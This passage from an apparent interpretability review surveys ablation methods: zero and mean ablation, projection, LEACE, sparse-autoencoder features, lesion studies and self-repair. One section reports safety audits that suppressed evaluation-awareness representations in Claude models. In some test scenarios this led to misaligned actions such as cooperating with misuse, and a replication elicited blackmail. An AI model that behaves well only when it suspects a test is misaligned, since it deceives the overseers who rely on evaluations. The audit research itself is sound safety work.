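These results are compatible with those for IOI. The experiments removed several components that the task depended on heavily, so deletion probably accounted for most of the damage. The median component of GPT-2 small, by contrast, contributes very little to IOI, so ablating it mostly measures spoofing. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because further damage doesn't lower it once an answer is wrong.

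In image models, the choice of replacement can reverse the conclusion. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a token. Some models add *registers*, extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and that the model uses to hold information about the whole image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers' activations after every layer and tested how well a simple classifier could still label the image from the model's output (*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*).

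| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the usual mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Replacing the registers of DINOv3 with zeros lowers accuracy by 36.6 points, but the model does just as well with registers from a different image as with the originals. Parodi and colleagues conclude that these models need plausible activity in the registers, not the particular content that each image produces. The evidence is weaker for DINOv3 than for DINOv2, because in DINOv3 the replacements hardly changed the representations of the patches (their cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). The registers' content may therefore vary too little between images to matter.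 The tests also used fixed features, and registers might do more in a model trained further for a new task.

Both models in this experiment also have a class token, which collects information about the whole image for the classifier. Replacing this token with either zeros or its mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. When zeroing a part does great damage and replacing it with its mean does none, the network depends on the part being normally active. When both do great damage, the network probably depends on content that varies from one input to the next, although a mean can itself disrupt a nonlinear network.

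### Off-distribution activations

Zeroing the registers creates an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the intact network does not produce on its normal inputs. Experimenters can avoid extreme values, but they can hardly avoid unusual combinations of values. The values of the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one neuron. Li and Janson argue that nearly every replacement therefore creates a combination that the intact network has not produced.

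A replacement can put a network in an abnormal state even when every number in it comes from a normal run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. They also tested three common techniques that alter directions within a network's state instead of replacing whole components, and all three moved the states away from their normal distribution.

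Many such states are harmless. If the next layer's weights reduce a change to zero, nothing after that layer can depend on it. In the second toy network, replacing 9 with 11 changes the component's output but not the answer. Grant and colleagues add that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out before the final output does not affect a claim about behaviour, but it could invalidate a claim about what an intermediate layer computes.

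An off-distribution state is misleading when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues build one in a small network whose internal state is four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units take the state as input, and the network outputs A if any of them is active. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and becomes active only if the result is above zero. The results for the four normal states are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so none of them activates this unit.

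An experimenter who wants to find out how the network recognises class A might take the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and add it to the first class-B state. The new state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs A, as expected. But the first two units are inactive, and the output comes from the third, which computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. No real class-A input activates that unit. When the experimenter moves the altered state back among the normal class-A states, the effect disappears.

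Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. The mean of the two class-A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network does not classify it as class A. A mean ablation would therefore make the network fail for a reason that has little to do with missing information.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed because its effect depends on context. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to their network. The altered state produces the answer A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above 0.75. Normal inputs never produce C when the context value is below 1. A test that used only values below 0.75 would have missed the change. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the network's states, excluding changes that don't affect later layers, and repeat the interventions in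 different contexts.

How far an intervention moves a model's internal state from its usual values is not enough to show whether the result is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responded only when a later layer's input exceeded every value it had reached on the test prompts, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify exactly which interventions had depended on them. The interventions inserted a state from another prompt or shifted the existing state to change the model's answer, so they resemble counterfactual ablation more than zero or mean ablation.

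Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from the normal states could identify the interventions that had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway. They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked such an intervention as farther from normal than a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means the interventions that used the planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than the genuine successes.

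Looking at what happened later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on normal inputs that lead to the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and the combination alone was abnormal.

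In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% on a test of verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen barred the intervention from using the directions the model normally relies on. The low rates are reassuring about ordinary experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, but the check for out-of-range neurons would have missed most pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal values.

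## Removing a direction or feature instead of a whole part

A network's concepts may not correspond to individual neurons or heads. If one neuron responds both to plural words and to past-tense verbs, silencing it disturbs both. If a hundred neurons each carry a little of the information that a word is plural, silencing any one of them changes almost nothing. Trying every group of them soon becomes impractical, because 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

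### Projecting out a direction

The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, which is a particular mixture of neurons. To ablate the direction, an experimenter measures how far the activation *x* extends along it and subtracts exactly that much:

*x′ = x − (x · d) d*

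Here *d* is a vector of length 1 that points in the chosen direction, and *x · d* is the sum of the products of the matching entries of *x* and *d*. Removing the direction in this way is a projection, which researchers also call directional ablation.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "plural" along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "past tense" along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The word "were" is both, and it produces the state (4.6, 2.8), which is 5 units of plural plus 2 units of past tense.

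| Operation | New state | Plural | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 | 2 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 2.8) | 2.24 | −1.68 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | (4.6, 0) | 2.76 | 3.68 |
| Project out plural | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing either neuron leaves about half of the plural signal and distorts the past-tense signal. Projection removes the first and leaves the second alone.

Projecting out one concept leaves the other intact only because their directions are at right angles. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. When they do, some directions must overlap. If "French" lies along (1, 0) in the same layer, projecting out plural also removes 36% of the French signal. Projection also sets the component along *d* to zero, and zero may be as abnormal a value for a direction as for a whole head.

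### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used projection to test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read from it. They studied BERT, a language model from Google that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors in BERT's last layer.
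2. Project out the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining vectors, and compare its accuracy with that of the intact model.

Any large change to the vectors might harm the predictions, so the team also removed an equal number of random directions. The intact model scored about 94% because its input in this version of the test included the word it had to predict.

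| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
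| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT's final step therefore did not need it, but earlier layers may still use it. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy when the target word was hidden.

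Part of speech mattered to the model's predictions. With the target word hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech types cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model then put words such as "rotate" and "final" where "and" and "a" belonged.

The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. When the word was hidden, the procedure erased the vectors completely, and accuracy was 4.7% for both the targeted and the random directions.

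In a second control, Elazar and colleagues checked whether the procedure had removed more than the property. They gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too. Retraining with added labels also improved the undamaged model by 3 to 4 points, which makes this control somewhat lenient.

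### What LEACE guarantees

Removing hundreds of directions to erase one property seems excessive, and *LEACE* (2023) proves that it is. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The central theorem is that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean vector. One half of the proof is short:

1. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output on that class's mean vector.
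2. For the usual (convex) measures of loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss on the average output.
3. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier gives the same output for every class mean, so a constant guess does at least as well.

Removing the differences between class means is therefore enough. With *k* classes, at most *k* − 1 of these differences are independent, so a two-class concept takes up a single direction. LEACE rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, projects out the differences, and then undoes the rescaling. This achieves the guarantee with the smallest average squared change to the data. LEACE resembles mean ablation because it sets each vector's component along the removed directions to the average instead of to zero.

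*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, and its method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older procedure removed 360, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common label. LEACE's method had little effect on word prediction when applied to any of about the first seven layers, and its largest effect was at layer 11. The older procedure did the most damage at layer 6, but because it removed 360 dimensions, it is hard to attribute that damage to the loss of part-of-speech information.

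LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, along some direction, nouns lie at −2 or 2 and verbs at −1 or 1, with all four values equally common. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer that computes the distance from zero can separate them perfectly. The guarantee also applies to loss, not accuracy. In the same example, a linear classifier that labels everything above 1.5 a noun gets all the verbs and half the nouns right, for 75% accuracy.

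Information can also survive erasure within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from a stricter one that must hold within each category of the main task. Suppose a model reads biographies to predict a person's job. Among nurses, women lie at 1 and men at −1 along some direction, and among surgeons the positions are reversed. With equal numbers in each group, men and women both average 0, so LEACE does not remove the direction, and anyone who knows a person's job can still use it to infer their gender.

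Later layers may also recompute what an experimenter has removed from an earlier one. To prevent this, *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information before every layer, fitting each erasure to the activity left after the previous ones. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of part of speech depends heavily on the method used.

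Even LEACE probably damages more than the information it targets when applied throughout a network. Using it to remove part-of-speech information from Pythia 12B, an open research model, raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. Guessing from word frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do at least that well.

### Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder

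Amnesic probing and LEACE need labelled examples, so they can remove only concepts that a researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

*h = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error*

Each *feature* has a fixed direction *dᵢ* and a strength *fᵢ*, which is zero on most inputs. Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. The error is the activation minus the sum.

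The two common ways to ablate a feature treat the error differently. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts *fᵢdᵢ* from the original activation, which leaves the error in place. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an experiment on a toy network, sets *fᵢ* to zero and passes on the rebuilt sum, which discards the error as well.

Discarding the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make a feature look far more important than it is. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 in the intact network, 8.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 8.2 when the experimenter also zeroes one feature. Comparing 8.2 with 10 gives an effect of −1.8, but −1.5 of this comes from discarding the error. The feature's own effect is 8.2 − 8.5 = −0.3, and even that is measured in an already damaged network. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but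 the error may contain part of the concept, in which case subtracting the feature doesn't remove the whole concept.

Features also depend on the autoencoder used to find them, whereas neurons are fixed by the network itself. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts can divide its activity differently, so that one feature in the first corresponds to several in the second. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares the effect of ablating a feature with the effect of ablating its closest match in another SAE, and also tries replacements built from up to eight features.

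Choosing features by their average behaviour can overlook important ones. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 100, with strength 10. On that input, the output changes by 1 for each unit of the feature's strength, and on the others it doesn't depend on the feature. The feature's average strength is 0.1 and the output's average sensitivity to it is 0.01, so multiplying the averages predicts an effect of 0.001. The true average effect of ablating it is 10 / 100 = 0.1, a hundred times larger, because the feature is active exactly when the output depends on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives a correction for this kind of error and finds that the correction outweighs the part based on average activation for a substantial share of the features its scores selected.

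### Whether features are more selective than neurons

Recent experiments show that removing a well-chosen feature affects a network more than removing a random one, though often only slightly more. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features, one at a time, in an image classifier. This lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average, which reduces its odds against another class whose logit stayed the same by about 9%. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. Even the selected features had small individual effects, apparently because the classifier's evidence was spread over many features.

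Removing more features at once doesn't necessarily show what a model uses. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeroing the 50 features that a probe relied on most lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features gave 19.2%. The probe was trained on the features themselves, so the result does not show whether the video model uses them.

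Random features are a weak baseline for judging selectivity, because many of them may have nothing to do with the task. To show that features are more selective than neurons, an experimenter would have to ablate both and compare the intended damage with the side effects in each case. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a suitable measure in its toy experiment, the loss of the target divided by the average change in everything else. A ratio of 40 would mean a precise ablation, and a ratio near 1 would mean general damage. Until researchers make this comparison in large models, it is plausible but not established that features are more selective.

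### Suppressing the representation of being tested

AI developers now use related methods in safety audits. A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, describes an attempt to check for this by suppressing the model's internal representation of the test.

The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from the model, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. The unaltered model took no misaligned actions, but in over 80% of the scenarios its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were computed from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the model's activity on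 a sentence about a real scenario from its activity on a sentence about a fictional one.

Here Anthropic used steering rather than projection, pushing the activations a fixed distance away from each vector at every position in the text. In the two-neuron example, projecting out plural reduces the plural signal of "were" from 5 to 0 and leaves a word with no plural signal unchanged. Subtracting a fixed 8 units takes "were" to −3 and the other word to −8. Steering can therefore insert an opposite signal as well as delete the original, which makes it closer to spoofing than projection is.

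Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though the rate for most vectors was between 0 and 5%. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

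The control makes it unlikely that steering by that amount in an arbitrary direction causes misbehaviour. It matches the ten SAE features better than the four prompt-based vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardise. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength for the largest effect that kept the text coherent, so 8–9% is the worst result from a search over vectors and strengths.

The effect also did not appear in every test. The rate stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. In a test about sabotaging research, it rose from zero to a few percent, or just one or a few cases out of 50.

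What the vectors represent is also uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that they may mix awareness of testing with representations of ethical behaviour, and that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. The label "fake or suspicious content" is especially ambiguous. A less suspicious model might cooperate with a harmful request because it no longer notices the harm, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In an earlier version of the model, the natural activity of four such features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

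In 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, this time with control vectors built from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. Suppressing test-related vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse, while the control vectors had smaller or insignificant effects.

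Neutral vectors may sometimes change a model's behaviour too. gentic.news reports that in a replication by the UK's AI Security Institute, using the open-weight model GLM-5, control vectors unrelated to testing changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario as much as the test-related ones did. If that is right, one or two neutral vectors are too few to show how much steering alone can change behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that vectors at right angles to each other can steer a model about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify one direction as the model's own representation of a concept.

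Researchers can test steering on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering made the model leave them out during an evaluation, as it would in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) found that steering another specially trained model worked less well than adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation. If steering barely changes a model's good behaviour, that behaviour may therefore still depend on awareness of the test, which the vector may have failed to suppress.

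## What removing single parts of trained networks has shown

Some of the earliest lesion experiments on trained networks compared the networks with damaged brains. One comparison was with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also confuse words that look alike ("scandal" and "sandals"), and some errors are of both kinds ("shirt" and "skirt"). Psychologists usually modelled reading as a series of separate stages. In such a model, each kind of error seems to require damage to a different stage, which makes it hard to explain why patients so rarely make one kind without the other.

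### A network with deep dyslexia

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network* (1991), Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn spellings into meanings, then damaged it. According to Plaut and Shallice's *Deep dyslexia* (1993), the network learned 40 short words from five categories, such as animals and foods. Letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units, each representing a feature such as having legs. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units.

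A spelling first produces a rough pattern of meaning. Over several rounds, the loop through the clean-up units pulls that pattern toward the nearest meaning the network has learned. The learned pattern where it settles is called an *attractor*. "Cat" and "cot" tend to start from similar patterns because their spellings are similar, and the attractors for "cat" and "dog" lie close together because their meanings are similar. Damage that shifts the pattern slightly can therefore make the network settle on "cot" or "dog" when it is given "cat".

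Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They repeated each kind of lesion ten times and tested all 40 words each time. The network's answer counted only if its final pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other. A wrong word picked at random would share a letter with the right one 36% of the time, a category 18%, and both 6%. With one exception, every type of lesion produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. Damage near the letter units produced more visual errors and damage near the meaning units produced more semantic ones, but even damage inside the clean-up loop produced some visual errors.

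A single lesion can therefore explain the mixture of symptoms. But it is hard to tell from the errors where the damage is, because lesions almost anywhere produce the same mixture. Plaut and Shallice later found the same mixture with other network designs. Still, reading 40 words with hand-picked features is very different from human reading, and neurologists have described a few patients who make errors of meaning but hardly any visual ones.

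After Hinton and Shallice cut the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words but at most 34% of the words in any other category. A second network, trained from different random starting weights, did not show this gap after the same lesion, so the gap was an accident of training. In a patient, such a gap might suggest that the brain stores food words separately.

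### Graceful degradation

A network tends to get worse gradually as it loses connections, because it stores each piece of information across many of them. Deleting a random tenth of a computer program's instructions, by contrast, will usually stop it from working. Suppose a meaning unit switches on when its input exceeds 5, and 100 connections supply 0.1 each. Cutting 30 of them leaves an input of 7, so the unit still works. The same proportion of damage would reduce another unit's input from 6 to about 4.2, and that unit would fail. Units have different margins, so they fail at different levels of damage, and the network's overall score declines gradually.

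In a forerunner of the dyslexia network, built by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, removing one of the 20 intermediate units made only 1.4% of the answers wrong. But performance can decline steeply even when it declines gradually, and the 1991 dyslexia network could read only 35% of its words after losing 30% of the connections from its letter units to its intermediate units. When it gave no clear answer, its pattern of meaning was still nearest to the right category 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so it had kept much of the information.

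*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* found similar resilience in a network that guides a robot as it moves a metal loop along a bent wire. Removing each of ten groups of neurons, one at a time, pushed the robot's movements in one direction regardless of the camera image, but never eliminated a movement. The location of the damage can matter as much as the amount, though. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain* that damage to both sides of a network was far worse than damage to one side, as it is in brains.

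### Selective units

If most single units are dispensable, the next step is to find the ones that are not. Units that respond to only one kind of thing are obvious candidates, and researchers in both fields have paid them special attention. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind. They gave every unit a score between 0 and 1:

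*selectivity = (mean activity for its strongest class − mean activity for all other classes) / (sum of the two means)*

A unit in their experiments was a neuron or, in image networks with filters, a whole filter. They held one unit's activity at zero at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images. In a network trained on small photographs, holding units at their mean activity did more damage than holding them at zero, the opposite of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. This is probably because these units output zero whenever the pattern they respond to is absent, so zero is a normal value for them.

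A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would do. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. For the photographs, which came from the ten-class set CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Most of that relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through them could be misleading.

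Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the answer depends on whether one looks at overall accuracy or at single classes. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is just the average of the class drops. Suppose a network recognises ten classes equally well, and an experimenter removes three units in turn:

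| Unit | Selectivity | Drop on class 1 | Drop on each other class | Overall drop | Largest class drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40 points | 0 | 4 points | 40 points |
| B | 0 | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the unselective unit B lowers overall accuracy the most, while removing the selective unit A causes the largest drop in accuracy on a single class. Unit C is as selective as A, but removing it alone has no effect because another unit does the same job. Units like C weaken the link between selectivity and either measure of importance.

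Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast in AlexNet, an image network they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit responded to beds. Setting its weights to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for (23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.1 points, about half of the overall drop. None of their single-unit removals lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but in the last convolutional layer, more than half of them lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

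The largest of 365 differences will be above zero by chance alone, so this measure needs a control. When Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units instead of single units, the largest drop for any class was smaller. They also used the properties of units in three networks to predict which class would be most affected by removing each unit in two other networks. These predictions were right 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among 365 classes.

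These results reconcile the two sets of measurements, but selectivity is still not a good guide to importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, so selectivity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation. Some selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Neuron 19 in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues is a clear example of a unit critical for one class, since removing it mainly destroyed the recognition of ones. Overall accuracy fell by 11.6 points, close to the most that losing one digit in ten can cause. Removing neuron 12, which served several digits, lowered accuracy by 44.5 points.

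Ablation also cannot show whether a network *needs* selective units. It tests only whether a trained network uses the ones it has, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. To test whether networks need them, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty for class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks could do without selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse. Like the design ablations in machine-learning papers, this result concerns what networks can learn, so it is compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues measured.

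### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, carried out similar tests on transformers, including one that translates English into French. Its encoder, which processes the English sentence, has six layers of 16 attention heads. The team replaced the output of each of these 96 heads with zeros, one at a time, and measured the model's BLEU score, which reflects how closely its translations match those of human translators. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

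They then kept only the best head in a layer and removed the rest. In BERT, which has 12 heads per layer, this made no significant difference in any layer. Most layers of the translation model also managed with one head, but a few did not. The worst affected was the last layer that carries information from the English side to the French side, where the score fell by 13.56 points. A head that looks redundant when removed alone may therefore be one of several that cannot all be removed without harm. The result was similar when they removed heads across the whole model, starting with those estimated to be least important. About 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be removed without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that.

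The division into important and unimportant heads develops during training. In a smaller translation model, nearly all heads mattered about equally after one or two passes through the training data. By the tenth pass, some heads had become dispensable. The important heads were also fairly stable across texts. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between two test sets from different sources.

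Removing a head can have little effect on average over ordinary text even if the head matters in specific contexts. When a token appears for the second time in a text, an *induction head* finds the first occurrence and raises the logit of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Abernathy" has already appeared, the head helps the model continue "Mrs" with "Abernathy". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic measured this kind of learning from context by comparing how well models predict tokens late and early in a text. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced how much better they predicted the late tokens. The evidence for large models was indirect, because the researchers had ablated the heads only in small ones.

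### Layers

Experiments that remove whole layers often retrain the model afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cut the later layers from several language models and trained the remaining layers to represent whole texts as vectors. The final training loss rose only slightly until 30–40% of the layers were removed. Like a design ablation, this kind of experiment shows what a shorter model can learn, not whether the original model uses its later layers.

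Hütten and colleagues tested layers without retraining, in DETR and two of its successors. They set a random 30% of the attention weights to zero in one block at a time. In DETR, damage to the encoder hurt box placement increasingly from the fourth block onward. In Deformable DETR, which attends to a few selected points of the image, only damage to the encoder's last block had much effect, a loss of 3.6 points. The third model, also called DINO but unrelated to the image models with registers, lost almost nothing whichever block they damaged.

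The three models classify objects about equally well when intact, so ablation revealed a difference that their classification scores did not show. Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience to its training rule, which uses errors at one decoder block to adjust the block before it as well. That is plausible, but DINO differs from the other models in several ways, and the experiment did not test the rule separately.

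### Single weights

A model that can lose most of its heads one at a time may still depend on a single weight. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that some language models contain "super weights", individual weights among billions whose removal ruins the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models by setting such weights to zero. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

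Super weights are usually in the last matrix of an MLP block, where they produce extremely large activations. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations on all 1,000 text samples. A large activation that appears in the same place on every text probably carries little information about any of them. In that case a super weight is like a radio's power cable, and removing it reveals almost nothing about how the model performs a particular task.

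Subramanian and colleagues also removed the largest weights from five other models, saw no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But super weights are defined by the spikes they cause, and the team selected these weights by size alone, so it may have missed the critical ones. They also describe the source of the OLMo weights inconsistently, as Yu's list in one passage and their own ranking by size in another.

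Weights that are vital to a trained model may be a poor choice for further training. Training only the 4,096 weights ranked most important in OLMo-1B lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised the score to 64%.

### Averages and separate tasks

How damaged a model seems can depend on the measure used. Removing the super weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, but its score on the science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test presents four answers and counts the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still assign the right answer a slightly lower perplexity than the other three.

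The same damage can worsen performance on one measure and improve it on another. When Hütten and colleagues damaged the attention through which DINO's decoder reads the image, box placement got worse but classification improved. When they removed the content queries, a set of learned vectors that DINO feeds to its decoder, classification rose by 1.15 points and box placement hardly changed. A model retrained without these vectors classified slightly better than one trained with them (86.9% against 85.45%) but placed boxes slightly worse (81.08% against 81.63%). Hütten and colleagues think the vectors help early in training and then become obsolete.

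A large, repeatable drop in performance after a single ablation is good evidence that the trained network depends on the part, as long as the replacement value did not cause the damage. A small average drop is much harder to interpret. Even a part with no backup may matter only on inputs that are rare in the test set. If removing an attention head lowers accuracy by 30 points on 1% of the inputs and doesn't change it on the rest, the average falls by only 0.3 points.

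Breaking the result down by class or task can reveal the rare cases, and it requires no further ablations because the experimenter already has the predictions. With many categories, as with many voxels, one may show a large drop by chance, so an experimenter can use half of the test inputs to find the most affected category and the other half to measure the drop. The average may be enough for an engineer who wants a smaller network, but someone who wants to know what the bed unit does needs the results for bedrooms.

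## How language models compensate for a removed part

Ablating a component can have little effect even on the inputs where it matters most. Removing it also changes what later components add to the residual stream, and if those changes shift the output toward the right answer, they offset part of the damage. This self-repair happens within one forward pass, the computation that turns a text into a prediction, so it involves no learning.

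### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Three attention heads, which the team called name movers, attend from the last position to the right name, such as "John" after "Mary gave the apple to", and raise its logit. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's.

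To check for name movers they had missed, the team removed the three known ones together, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads now pushed the output directly towards the right name. Before the ablation, four of these *backup name movers* had behaved much like the originals, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the wrong name.

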